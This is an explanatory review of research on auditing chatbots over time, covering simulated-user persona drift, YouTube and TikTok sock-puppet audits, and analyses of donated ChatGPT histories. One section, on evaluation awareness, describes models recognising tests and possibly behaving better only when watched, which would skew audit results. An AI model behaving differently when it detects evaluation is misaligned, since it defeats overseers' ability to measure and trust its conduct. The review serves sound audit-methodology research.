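More capable models are not reliably better simulators. Zhou and colleagues combined their measures of behavior, task success and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. Different groups of people scored 92.7 compared with one another, and the best simulator scored 76.0. In a small test, the researchers rewrote GPT-5-mini's instructions to reflect what they had learned about real users, but its score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The new instructions made some habits more realistic and others less so.

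Training on real users' messages may help more. UserLM, a model trained on WildChat, was closer to real users than the prompted models on most of Liu, Yun and colleagues' measures, but it had an advantage because some of their test conversations also came from WildChat. In the customer-service tasks, UserLM scored 62.0, well below several general-purpose models. A simulator trained on one kind of conversation may therefore be a poor choice for another.

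Some simulators pass for human. In *SWE-Together*, a 2026 study of coding assistants, annotators compared pairs of sessions and tried to pick the one with the real user. They chose the simulated one 46 percent of the time, which is not reliably different from guessing. But programmers' messages are mostly about the task, while a study of flattery or dependence needs users who talk about their lives. For mental health conversations, *VERA-MH* (2026) notes that it is unclear what counts as realistic. Therapy transcripts are a poor standard because people usually write to chatbots much more directly than they speak to therapists.

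### Simulated users over weeks and months

A long audit needs a simulated user who stays recognizably the same person, but language models tend to lose an assigned persona as a conversation goes on. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the roles of fictional characters and continued each dialogue for more than 100 rounds. The models gradually returned to their default behavior, especially when they also had practical tasks to do.

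Newer models also drift from their assigned personas. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns in which models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 played students with ADHD. Repeating the full persona description during the conversation reduced the loss of persona by 35 to 38 percent, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22 to 27 percent. The best method, which reduced the loss by 87 percent, was to have another model check which traits had faded and write specific corrections. Special training can also help. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, used it to reduce inconsistencies by more than 55 percent, though neither study eliminated the problem.

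Researchers have to score the simulator's messages to detect when it loses its persona, because asking it to describe itself will not reveal the loss. *Stable Personas* (2026) reports that simulated people kept giving consistent descriptions of themselves while their persona faded from their conversation.

The simulated bakery owner may start out anxious and disorganized but write like a calm assistant by the twentieth message. The chatbot may respond to the new tone, and a judge may record a change in the chatbot that the simulator caused. This is a use effect that looks like drift. Restating the persona at the start of every session limits the problem, but the account's history will still contain any messages written after the persona faded.

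The events in a simulated user's life can also escalate implausibly. Mitchell and colleagues warn that models produce unrealistic scenarios as simulations get longer and can go in more directions, though they don't measure how often this happens. In Kirgis and colleagues' ChatGPT audit, one simulated user agreed to call a crisis line, then reported being in an ambulance and finally at the hospital, while apparently chatting without a break.

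Real cases can take far longer. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined records from 19 people, with about 391,000 messages across 4,761 conversations, an average of 250 conversations per person. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the average was about 82, so a minority must have been extremely long. A 20-turn simulation can't reproduce this pattern.

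The simulator may also stereotype the persona. If the persona is a 70-year-old widow, the simulator may make her lonely and bad with computers because its training data links those traits. The chatbot may then save these traits as memories, and its later answers will partly reflect the simulator's stereotype. *VERA-MH* warns that the risk is greater for personas who belong to several social groups.

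Simulated users also usually experience nothing between sessions. *TWICE* (2026) notes that simulators typically treat a user's characteristics as fixed or slowly changing, without showing how events alter behavior. A real user who plans to open a bakery might return after the bank has refused her a loan or her sister has talked her out of it. A simulated user hears only from the chatbot, so an audit may exaggerate how much flattery can influence someone.

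Some recent simulators invent events. In *E2Sim* (Gong, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a user's actions have delayed consequences in a shared simulated world. In one 60-day simulation, the system produced fewer near-duplicate actions than four simpler methods. *LifeSim* (2026) also generates life events, and used GPT-4o to judge whether they were natural and consistent with the user's profile. These tests show that the events are more varied or seem plausible, but not that real people would change in the same way.

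### When a chatbot recognizes a test

A chatbot may also behave differently because a conversation looks like a test. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from ordinary use evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mix of test records and real conversations and asked which were which. They scored each model by the probability that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect discrimination. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model scored highest among those tested from that company. Because the researchers asked directly, they treat these scores as an upper limit on what the models would notice unprompted.

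Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that GPT-5.2 labeled at least 98.9 percent of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38 percent of real ChatGPT conversations. The model relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. A persona who chats about a bakery would show fewer of these signs, but neither study tested sock-puppet accounts, so how often chatbots recognize them is unknown.

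Evidence is mixed on whether recognizing a test changes a model's behavior. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a recent study that found little effect when reasoning models' output stated that they were being tested. But Li and colleagues cite experiments in which altering the internal signals associated with test awareness changed safety-related behavior. These signals can also be present without being mentioned in a model's output. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that internal activity distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models examined. Outside auditors of commercial chatbots can't inspect that activity.

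The problem could arise without any attempt to deceive. Providers can train chatbots with simulated users, and *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) warns that a chatbot able to distinguish simulated users from real ones may learn to behave better only with the simulated ones. An audit using a similar simulator would then find an improvement that real users don't get.

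The size of such a bias may change when the model does, which would mislead a study of drift. Suppose a chatbot flatters real users in 30 percent of answers in both January and July. In the audit it does the same unless it recognizes a test, in which case it flatters in only 10 percent. If it recognizes 20 percent of the audit's conversations in January and 60 percent in July, the audit will report:

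- January: 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 = 26 percent
- July: 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 10 = 18 percent

The researchers would report an 8-point improvement, although nothing had changed for real users. The comparison between fresh and aged accounts has a similar weakness. Months of simulated conversation may contain more signs of a test than a single probe, so the chatbot could flatter the aged accounts less, which would make the effect of history look too small.

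An audit that finds no increase in flattery is therefore weak evidence that real users are not experiencing one. Finding an increase is stronger evidence, but it could also be misleading, since a model may behave worse if it treats the situation as unreal.

Using real messages reduces the problem. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations and had a model write only the next reply. Signs of test awareness appeared at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in ordinary use. Outside researchers can do something similar with WildChat, though less accurately. Estimates of how often models misbehaved were off by an average factor of 2.44 when based on WildChat, compared with 1.75 when based on recent private conversations.

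Researchers can also check a simulation against a smaller number of real people. Zhou and colleagues recommend having humans repeat some easy and hard tasks to see whether the main conclusions hold. To check for drift, a few dozen volunteers could send the audit's probes from their own accounts in January and July. If flattery rises in the simulated accounts but not in the volunteers' accounts, the researchers should not assume that the rise affects the public.

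## What audits of YouTube and TikTok found about simulated and real accounts

Researchers have compared simulated and real users on video platforms for longer than on chatbots. Much of this work is about whether YouTube's recommender system, the software that chooses which videos to offer each viewer, draws people toward extremist channels. Yesilada and Lewandowsky's *Systematic review* (2022) found that most early studies ignored a viewer's history. Later studies considered it, but those using sock puppets and those observing real viewers seemed to reach opposite conclusions.

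### Why the evidence on YouTube disagreed

*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) used 100,000 sock puppets. Each one watched 100 videos with the same political slant, for 30 seconds each, to build a watch history, then started from a political video and followed successive "up next" recommendations.

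At the first step, 1.2 percent of recommendations led to channels that the researchers counted as problematic, including conspiracy and white identitarian channels. By the tenth step, the share was 2.5 percent, and 36.1 percent of the sock puppets had received at least one such recommendation. The political slant of the videos hardly changed. For the most right-wing group, it moved from 0.77 to 0.79 on a scale that ends at 1.

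*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) is a study of real viewers. Between July and December 2020, 1,181 Americans used a browser extension that saved a copy of each YouTube video page they opened, so the researchers could see both what people watched and what YouTube had recommended. They looked for "alternative" channels, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalized, and "extremist" channels, such as white supremacist ones.

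Critics of YouTube describe a "rabbit hole" in which recommendations lead someone to ever more extreme videos. Chen and colleagues turned this idea into four conditions and applied them one after another:

| Condition added | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The new channel was of a more extreme type than the last one | 0.07% | 5.4% |
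| The person did not subscribe to the new channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The person did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Just 0.6 percent of participants accounted for 80 percent of the time spent on extremist channels, and about 85 percent of the views came from people who already subscribed to such a channel. Nearly half the views of extremist videos immediately followed a visit to a page outside YouTube.

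The 36.1 percent of sock puppets and the 3.0 percent of people measure different things. Haroon and colleagues counted recommendations received, while Chen and colleagues counted recommendations that people followed, and left out subscribers. Haroon and colleagues also used a much broader list of 4,150 channels, including some socialist and religious conservative ones.

The two studies agree more closely on what YouTube recommends. When Chen and colleagues' participants watched an alternative channel, 47.9 percent of the recommendations beside the video led to another alternative channel. Such recommendations were very rare beside mainstream news and other videos, which made up about 97 percent of views. People watching extremist videos disproportionately chose recommendations for alternative or extremist channels, which made up 54.3 percent of the recommendations on the page but 73.8 percent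 of those they followed.

Chen and colleagues treat their rabbit-hole figures as a lower bound. The extension did not work on phones, and Trump voters were less common among the people who installed it than in the full survey sample. Some participants may also have followed recommendations to extremist channels and subscribed to them before YouTube changed its system in 2019, and these people would appear in the data as existing fans.

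Sock-puppet audits can also produce conflicting results. Haroon and colleagues saw signs of a right-wing bias in YouTube's recommendations, while *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* (2023), an audit with 360 accounts, reports the opposite. The two audits sorted political content differently, which may explain part of the difference.

### The amplification paradox

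*The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) examines why YouTube's recommender does not lead more people to watch extreme content if it favors such content. The paper's explanation is that sock puppets accept whatever YouTube offers, while people choose what to watch.

They tested this idea in a simulation with 600 users, 600 videos and five political topics, from far left to far right. The topics at either end appealed strongly to a few users and hardly at all to the rest. The simulated recommender used collaborative filtering, which means that it offered each user what similar users had watched. Its score for a video was

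*score = Σ cₖ sₖ / Σ cₖ*

where *cₖ* is the similarity between the user's viewing history and that of another user *k*, and *sₖ* is 1 if user *k* has watched the video and 0 otherwise. The sums cover the ten most similar users.

In an invented example, a viewer has only two similar users, one of whom has watched a certain conspiracy video. If that user's similarity to the viewer is 0.8 and the other's is 0.2, the video scores 0.8. If the viewer then ignores conspiracy videos and watches cooking videos, so that the similarities change to 0.3 and 0.7, the score falls to 0.3 and the system becomes less likely to offer the conspiracy video again.

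Horta Ribeiro and colleagues then compared two ways of choosing from 20 recommendations made by the same system. When users picked at random, the system offered them more and more far-left and far-right videos, wherever they had started. For users who started with a far-right video, the share of far-right recommendations rose from about 13 to 17 percent over 20 steps. When users chose by taste, they watched no more far-left or far-right content than they would have picked from the whole catalog without a recommender.

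The researchers compare their model to an existence proof. It shows that both sets of findings can be true at once, but not that YouTube works this way. They ran it with one set of parameters and gave users fixed tastes. If recommendations gradually change what people like, the model will underestimate the influence of recommendations.

Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that their sock puppets always followed the recommendations. They also note that about 70 percent of what people watch on YouTube comes from recommendations. That figure includes videos viewers picked from a list, so it doesn't show that people accept whatever comes next. An audit that follows every recommendation represents someone who leaves autoplay running better than it represents a typical viewer.

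Research on Twitter supports this. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes an earlier audit in which sock puppets built networks of accounts to follow, some using Twitter's suggestions and some ignoring them. Those that ignored the suggestions ended up with more uniform networks. Without that comparison group, the researchers could easily have blamed the recommender for any uniformity they found.

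Testing a platform's controls with sock puppets also doesn't show how much those controls help users in practice. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) had sock puppets fill their homepages with one topic and then try to get rid of it. Clicking "Not interested" removed 88 percent of the unwanted recommendations on average. But 44 percent of the 300 American adult YouTube users the researchers surveyed did not know the button existed.

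### Counterfactual bots

To measure the recommender's effect, researchers need to know what the same person would have watched without making their own choices. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) approximated this in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They selected 125 viewing histories of 120 videos each from desktop browsing records that the research company Nielsen had collected from 87,988 Americans. Most of the histories came from people who watched far-right channels, because a random sample would have included very few such people.

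For each history, the experiment went as follows:

1. Four logged-in accounts watched the person's first 60 videos in the original order. The software also copied the person's viewing times and pauses at half their length, up to a limit. At this point, YouTube had the same information about all four accounts.
2. One account, the control, continued with the next 60 videos that the person had really watched.
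3. The other three accounts switched to fixed rules for 60 videos. One always took the top video in the sidebar, another took a random video from the sidebar, and the last took a random video from the homepage.
4. The researchers scored every video for partisanship and compared the control with each of the other accounts.

They defined the contribution of the person's taste as

*preference = y(person's own path) − y(rule-based path)*

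where *y* is the partisanship of the videos watched. If the recommender pushed people toward extremes, the accounts that relied on it would watch more partisan videos than the person had, and the difference would be negative.

The difference was positive under all three rules. In a regression that controlled for the mix of videos in the first phase, the baseline difference ranged from 0.016 for random sidebar videos to 0.047 for random homepage videos. These are small on a scale where anything within 0.08 of zero counts as centrist, but each additional far-right video in the first phase added 0.002 to 0.003. The paths hardly differed for centrist viewers, while for the heaviest far-right viewers the recommendations were clearly more moderate than what they had chosen themselves.

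Copying real histories can't remove one weakness of the design. A person's history includes videos that YouTube recommended to them at the time, so if those recommendations shaped their taste, the experiment can't separate that influence from the person's own preference. It measures what would happen if viewers let the recommender choose for them from now on, but doesn't show how their existing preferences formed.

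A second experiment tested how long a viewing history keeps affecting recommendations. Accounts copied a far-right viewer's history for either 30 or 120 videos, then switched to a centrist viewer's. Far-right recommendations practically disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos, regardless of the length of the earlier history. They lasted longer on the homepage, where some remained after 90 videos, and they faded more slowly there after the 120-video history.

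The accounts watched months' worth of videos in two or three days, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues can't rule out that YouTube would respond differently at normal speed. The data also came only from desktop computers and only from after YouTube's 2019 changes.

Researchers can also control the recommendations and let real people choose what to watch. In the experiments in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), participants repeatedly chose one of four videos. For some, three of the four shared the political slant of the last video, while others got two from each side. The slanted selection had only limited effects on participants' attitudes. But each participant chose at most five videos in a single sitting, so the experiments don't show what months of recommendations would do.

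### Repeating TikTok audits after three years

Audits of TikTok usually study the For You feed, an endless series of videos that TikTok selects for each user. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce two earlier audits of what makes this feed more personalized, and part of a third. The work took about nine person-months over five months.

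Some of the difficulty came from the earlier studies. One study's published code was incomplete, and the link to another's no longer worked. The papers also left out details such as how long accounts should watch a video. In some tests, the earlier accounts had watched the videos they were supposed to like for less time than the others. TikTok's web page also had a new structure, which changed again several times during the project and differed between countries. About a quarter of the videos were advertisements.

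Mosnar and colleagues rewrote the code and ran pairs of accounts in January and February 2025. In most tests, one account in each pair watched videos in a standard way, while the other also took an action such as liking certain videos. Accounts typically watched 250 videos in each of four sessions, about a day apart.

| | Earlier audits | 2025 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Action with the strongest effect on the feed | Following a creator | Watching a video for longer |
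| Effect of watching more than 75% of a video | Little additional effect | Strong effect when accounts watched it four times over |
| Similarity between the feeds of two accounts that behaved identically | 35% | 10% |
| Share of videos that matched the account's interests | 30–50% | About 36% |

Only the last finding held up clearly. The differences in the others may not reflect changes in TikTok's algorithm, because the researchers had also updated the accounts' interests and corrected the viewing times, and the videos on the platform were different. An exact repetition was impossible, partly because one earlier audit had used a sports event that was long over.

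The size of the location effect also depended on how similarity was scored. When Mosnar and colleagues compared feeds by the proportion of hashtags they shared, moving an account to another country usually made a very large difference. The difference was much smaller when they counted two videos as similar if they shared a single hashtag. By that measure, two American accounts were 80 to 90 percent similar, and an American and a foreign account were about 65 percent similar.

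After the audit, the researchers checked whether TikTok had recorded what their test accounts did. They requested the accounts' files under European data protection law, which entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. The lists of watched videos matched what the accounts had watched almost exactly, but likes and follows were missing for most accounts. Ordinary accounts used only through the website had the same gaps, so TikTok was apparently not responding to bots. Likes and follows made in the mobile app did appear.

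The missing records weaken one of the study's main conclusions. Following a creator may have had less effect than watching because the recommender never received the follows. The missing records do not prove this, since the recommender could use data that the file leaves out. But without checking the file, the researchers would have had no reason to doubt that their accounts had carried out the automated actions. The same doubt applies to earlier audits that used the website. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) avoids the problem by auditing the mobile app.

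Audits can also check whether training an account had the intended effect. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* trained accounts to appear left-leaning or right-leaning, then examined about 60 recommended videos per account to see whether TikTok had detected the leaning, before comparing the comments the accounts saw.

### New accounts every week

For *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) opened 21 new TikTok accounts on Android phones every week for 27 weeks before the election. They set each phone's location and internet connection to appear to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Most accounts watched up to 400 videos supporting one party for a day, then watched the For You feed for six days. The researchers then wiped the phones and started again.

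Of 567 runs, 323 succeeded and produced about 284,000 recommendations. Accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.5 percent more content that matched their politics than accounts trained on Democratic videos. Democratic-trained accounts got more material from the other side, most of it attacking Democrats. The number of likes, views and comments did not explain the difference. However, 8 of the 12 sources of Democratic training videos were office holders, while the Republican sources were more often independent creators, so TikTok may have responded to the type of source as well as to party.

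Feeds on both sides became more partisan as the election approached. No account was more than a week old, so long-term use can't explain this trend. TikTok's algorithm may have changed, or people may have been posting different content, and the audit can't separate the two. It also doesn't show what happens to an account after months of use.

The researchers compared these results with a survey of 1,008 American TikTok users. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to report that content favoring their own party had increased. This matches the direction of the audit's results but is weak confirmation, because the survey asked people to remember changes over a year in accounts they had used normally, and its sample was not nationally representative.

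In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) used more selective accounts than Haroon and colleagues' sock puppets. They analyzed three pairs of German accounts over ten days in December 2025. The users in each pair had the same gender and the same interest in beauty, fitness or gaming, but one was 16 or 17 and the other 20 or 21. A language model read each video's description, and the account watched, liked and saved the video if it matched the interest and skipped it otherwise.

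The audit tested whether TikTok obeys a European ban on using profiles of minors to target advertisements. Official advertisements showed no consistent sign of such targeting. But 92 percent of the brand and influencer promotions, labeled and unlabeled, that the younger beauty fan received were about beauty, compared with 6 percent for minors with other interests. The audit used only one account of each kind, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but chance differences between accounts are unlikely to produce a gap that large.

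### What carries over to chatbots

A simulated user who trusts everything a chatbot writes resembles a sock puppet that follows every recommendation. The "seeker" in Kirgis and colleagues' ChatGPT audit was close to such a user. Simulating one can show how a chatbot treats people who never resist, but not how common those conversations are. On YouTube, people's own choices kept most of them away from extremist videos. The effect of users' choices is harder to predict with a chatbot, because an objection may lead it to correct a mistake or to give in and become more flattering.

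The checks on TikTok accounts apply directly to chatbot accounts. Researchers can download their own accounts' records to check whether they contain the expected messages and memories before attributing a chatbot's behavior to an account's history. They can also publish all their code and probes, since a later team would otherwise struggle to tell whether the chatbot or the method had changed.

Chatbots are easier to study than TikTok in one respect. New TikTok accounts may see different videos from month to month because people post different things. A chatbot with web search turned off doesn't draw on a changing catalog, so if new accounts start getting different answers to fixed probes, that is clearer evidence of an update effect.

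Chatbot answers are harder to measure than video recommendations. A video is the same in every feed, so researchers can label it once and count it wherever it appears. A chatbot writes new text each time, so a judge has to score every answer. A feed also shows the videos a user doesn't choose, which let Chen and colleagues compare what YouTube offered with what people chose. A chatbot usually gives only one answer. Researchers can generate more answers to the same message, but the user never had the chance to choose among them.

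Chatbots may not have a close equivalent to YouTube's "forgetting" either, because a chatbot can stop mentioning a topic while a note about it stays in memory.

Copying real histories is the hardest part to transfer to chatbots. Hosseinmardi and colleagues' accounts could play the next video on a person's list regardless of what YouTube had just recommended. But a chatbot user's messages often reply to the previous answer, so they have the same weakness as a fixed script: a counterfactual bot could copy them only until the chatbot's answers began to differ from the ones the user had received.

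## How donated conversation histories are collected and analysed

A donated history contains both sides of each conversation, so researchers can see what a chatbot wrote to a real person without imitating that person. But providers design these files for users, not researchers, and leave out much of what shaped each answer.

### From a user's request to a research file

To donate her ChatGPT history, the woman with the bakery plan would first request an export in ChatGPT's settings. According to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, the export can take up to seven days to arrive, and the download link then works for 24 hours. Users of Business and Enterprise accounts can't request an export themselves, so donations probably miss much office work. Many people also drop out before donating. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) describes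 one project in which 767 of 2,884 participants finished the study and donated.

The export is a compressed folder. Its main file holds her conversations, and others hold her account profile, her ratings of answers, and any images or documents. She uploads some of this to the researchers' website, and how much they receive depends on the study:

- Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, required the conversations, made most other files optional and did not collect the account profile. They paid $5 for the conversations and smaller amounts for the rest.
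- Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, had a script on the donor's own computer remove names and contact details before the upload.
- *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) describes a tool that reads the history in the donor's browser and has language models label the messages. The 52 donors shared only the labels, times and summary statistics for 140,834 messages.

Sharing only labels exposes less about the donor, but nobody can later check the labels against the text or score the conversations with a better judge.

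The researchers must then turn the export into a table. In ChatGPT's export, each message points to the one before it and to any that follow, so a conversation can branch, according to Portable AI Memory's *OpenAI / ChatGPT*, a community guide to the format. If the bakery owner rewrote a question, the file may contain both versions and both answers, and researchers who count every branch will count that question twice.

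The file format also changes over time. A tool from the research group Epoch AI accepts both older and newer layouts. According to its instructions, users with large accounts receive several conversation files, so a program that reads only one would miss part of their histories.

*How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical cleaned file of 10,536 messages from 36 American students. Each row contained an arbitrary user number, the conversation's title and number, the time, the student's text and ChatGPT's reply. The researchers kept no record of which student had donated which history.

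Conversations in such a file don't always correspond to sessions. In Karnam and colleagues' data, the average conversation had only six turns (a turn is one user message and its answer) but lasted 16.6 hours from beginning to end, so some users must have returned to old chats after long breaks. To study change from session to session, researchers need to split conversations at long gaps in the timestamps.

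Timestamps can also reveal changes in use that are unrelated to the chatbot. The students' activity fell during spring break, the summer and the December holidays, so a comparison of April with July could reflect differences in use caused by the academic calendar. Each history also stops at the donation, whether or not the person kept using ChatGPT, so its end date doesn't show when they stopped.

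### What the export leaves out

The table sorts the contents of a ChatGPT export by the three terms that determine the chatbot's behavior.

| | What the export holds | What it lacks or may lack |
|---|---|---|
| *V*, the version | Time of each message; usually a model label | System prompt, filters, experiments run on the account |
| *H*, the history | Past chats; a log of notes saved to memory | Deleted and temporary chats; what the memory supplied for each answer |
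| *X*, the questions | The user's messages and uploaded files | Questions in deleted chats or on other accounts |

The GPT-4o label covers answers from before, during and after the April 2025 update that made the model more flattering. Researchers can separate these periods by date, but only roughly if the provider released the update to users on different days. No published description of the export mentions a field recording whether an account was in an A/B test. Averaging over hundreds of donors reduces this problem, but it remains serious for anyone trying to explain a change in one person's history.

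According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a deleted chat disappears from the user's account immediately and can't be recovered through an export. But a memory that ChatGPT saved during that chat can remain, according to OpenAI's description of the memory feature. The bakery owner might delete a conversation about her debts and still get more cautious answers because of it. Researchers would then have no record of the conversation that caused the caution.

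Temporary chats also stay out of the history unless the user saves them, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. Their absence matters more for the use effect than for the history effect, because temporary chats don't create or update memories, but people may use them for their most sensitive questions.

### What donated records reveal about ChatGPT's memory

Dash and colleagues examined the saved memories of 80 of Karnam and colleagues' donors. ChatGPT's older memory design used an internal tool called "bio", which left a confirmation in the conversation whenever it changed the memory. The researchers traced each confirmation back to the saved text and the user's message that led to it. All the entries came from 65 of the 80 donors.

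OpenAI's stated policy was for ChatGPT not to save sensitive details unless asked. But 28 percent of the memory entries contained personal data as European law defines it, and 7 percent contained data in specially protected categories, most often health. About a third of the donors had health information in memory.

Most entries reflected what the user had written. On average, 84 percent of an entry's words also appeared in the user's messages from that conversation or in earlier memories. The figure was 47 percent when only the message that triggered the entry was counted. Shared words are weak evidence of accuracy, since "User likes jazz" and "User hates jazz" differ by one word. As a better test, GPT-4o judged the entries, rating 77 percent as directly stated or paraphrased, 14 percent as logical inferences, and 9 percent as weakly supported or unsupported. When one donor asked for bands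 like Nirvana, ChatGPT noted that the user liked Nirvana. Some of the low ratings were probably mistakes, because GPT-4o did not have access to files that users had uploaded.

Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* is a larger but less thoroughly checked analysis, covering 12,112 memories from 766 donors. Only 0.6 percent of the memories showed any sign that the user had requested them, compared with the 4 percent that Dash and colleagues found. The two studies used different methods and donors from different countries, but in both, ChatGPT created nearly all the memories without a request.

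Researchers studying drift can use the log to reconstruct roughly which memories an account held on a given date, but not which of them ChatGPT used in a particular answer. The log is also incomplete from April 2025 onward, when ChatGPT began using past chats as well as saved entries. The newest design keeps revising its memories, so researchers would need a dated copy of each version, which a single export may not contain.

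### Three hundred ChatGPT histories

Karnam and colleagues published the most detailed study so far of how donated conversations change over time. They recruited 300 ChatGPT users through Prolific, half of them in the United States and half in Germany, Italy, Spain and France. Each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. They donated 138,231 conversations with 825,672 turns, dating from December 2022 to January 2026. The trend analysis covers January 2023 to October 2025, because too few donors were active outside that period.

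GPT-4o labeled the conversations. The researchers chose it partly because it belongs to OpenAI, which already had the data. The labels covered five subjects:

- **Topic:** what the conversation was about, in 40 categories.
- **Human-like language:** whether users addressed ChatGPT as if it were a person, and whether ChatGPT presented itself as one.
- **Relationship:** whether the user treated ChatGPT as an assistant, an advisor or a companion.
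- **Personal data:** whether the user revealed any.
- **Steering:** whether ChatGPT ended its answer with a question or suggestion, and whether the user followed it.

To check the labels, two of the researchers annotated 50 conversations containing 262 turns, and a third settled their disagreements. The table shows how well the humans agreed with each other and how often GPT-4o matched their final labels. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

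| Label | Agreement between humans (kappa) | Accuracy of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.71 | 70% |
| Human-like language, user | 0.85 | 82% |
| Human-like language, ChatGPT | 0.97 | 83% |
| Relationship | 0.78 | 72% |
| Personal data | 0.88 | 79% |
| Steering | 0.83 | 75% |

Karnam and colleagues suggest that the humans found the task almost as hard as GPT-4o did. That is plausible for topics, but not for ChatGPT's human-like language, where the humans agreed almost perfectly but GPT-4o got about one message in six wrong.

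The main trends were as follows. Most of the changes began around the release of GPT-4o in May 2024.

| | Earlier | By 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's messages that presented it as human-like | About 30% | About 60% |
| Users' messages that treated it as human-like | 20–30% | 20–30% |
| Donors who used it as a companion at least once in a month | About 40% | Nearly 70% |
| Average share of a donor's turns spent in that way | 5.7% | 9.1% |
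| Donors who revealed personal data | 60–70% | Over 90% |
| Conversations in which the user followed a suggestion | About 11% | Almost 50% |

The "human-like" label covers some ordinary language. Two thirds of the ChatGPT messages with this label contained claims to personhood, such as the word "I", and over a third expressed an internal state, as in "I am glad". Only 9 percent included relationship-building language, such as expressions of sympathy. Among the labeled user messages, 72 percent addressed ChatGPT as "you", and others were labeled because they contained "please" or slang.

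### Did ChatGPT change, or did its users?

Karnam and colleagues conclude that the conversations became more human-like because the model's output changed, not because users behaved differently. Donated data can't prove this, since nobody held the questions constant, but it can show how much of the rise from 30 to 60 percent could have other explanations.

Random labeling errors are unlikely to have produced it. Suppose GPT-4o correctly classified 83 percent of human-like messages and 83 percent of the others. If the true rate is *p*, the measured rate is

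*m = 0.83p + 0.17(1 − p) = 0.17 + 0.66p*

A measured rise from 30 to 60 percent would then correspond to a true rise from about 20 to 65 percent, so the errors would have hidden part of the change. But GPT-4o may have made different errors on older and newer models' answers, and a sample of 50 conversations is too small to rule that out.

The flat rate among users counts against a simple form of the use effect, in which people began writing more warmly and ChatGPT responded with similar warmth. However, the measure captures how people addressed ChatGPT but not what they told it, so a user who wrote "Can you fix this formula?" in 2023 and "Can you tell me why I'm so lonely?" in 2025 would get the same label both times.

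Other evidence helps to fill this gap. The donors' topics did change. Compared with GPT-3.5 conversations, GPT-4o conversations were 33 percent more often about health and 52 percent less often about programming, while role-play nearly tripled. If the share of turns on topic *k* is *wₖ* and the rate of human-like answers on that topic is *rₖ*, the overall rate is

*R = Σ wₖ rₖ*

When *rₖ* is about the same for every topic, changing the mix of topics hardly affects *R*. Karnam and colleagues found similar rates across topics, so a shift from programming to health can't explain much of the rise. They needed to check this because other measures do depend on the topic. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) linked differences in how ChatGPT answered people with more symptoms of depression to conversations about health and support. It found no reliable difference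 in sycophancy in a random sample of their other conversations.

Users also revealed more about themselves, which might prompt ChatGPT to reply "I'm sorry to hear that". Users disclosed personal data in 26 percent of turns in which ChatGPT was human-like and 20 percent of those in which it was not. Given that ChatGPT was human-like in 47.1 percent of all turns, this works out to about 54 percent of turns with a disclosure and 45 percent of those without. Even if users had gone from never disclosing anything to disclosing something in every turn, this would explain a rise of only about 9 points.

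Voice mode is another possible explanation, because people are more likely to treat a spoken assistant as a companion. Donors treated ChatGPT as a companion in 35.2 percent of audio turns, 13.7 percent of other turns and 14.2 percent of turns overall, which implies that only about 2 percent of turns were spoken. Even if that share had grown from nothing to 10 percent by the end and every spoken answer was human-like, the overall rate would have risen by only 7 points, assuming the rate for written answers stayed at 30 percent.

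The published figures aren't enough to set a similar limit on the effect of longer chats. ChatGPT may become more personal as a conversation goes on, and companion conversations grew longer during the study. Comparing only the first answer in each conversation would remove most of this effect.

The arrival of new users is also hard to rule out as an explanation. The donors' histories covered an average of 714 days in a period of almost three years, so many of the people in the 2025 figures were not using ChatGPT in early 2023. If later users asked for friendlier answers in ways that the user label missed, the average would rise even if no individual donor's answers changed. Researchers could check this by following only the donors who were active throughout the period.

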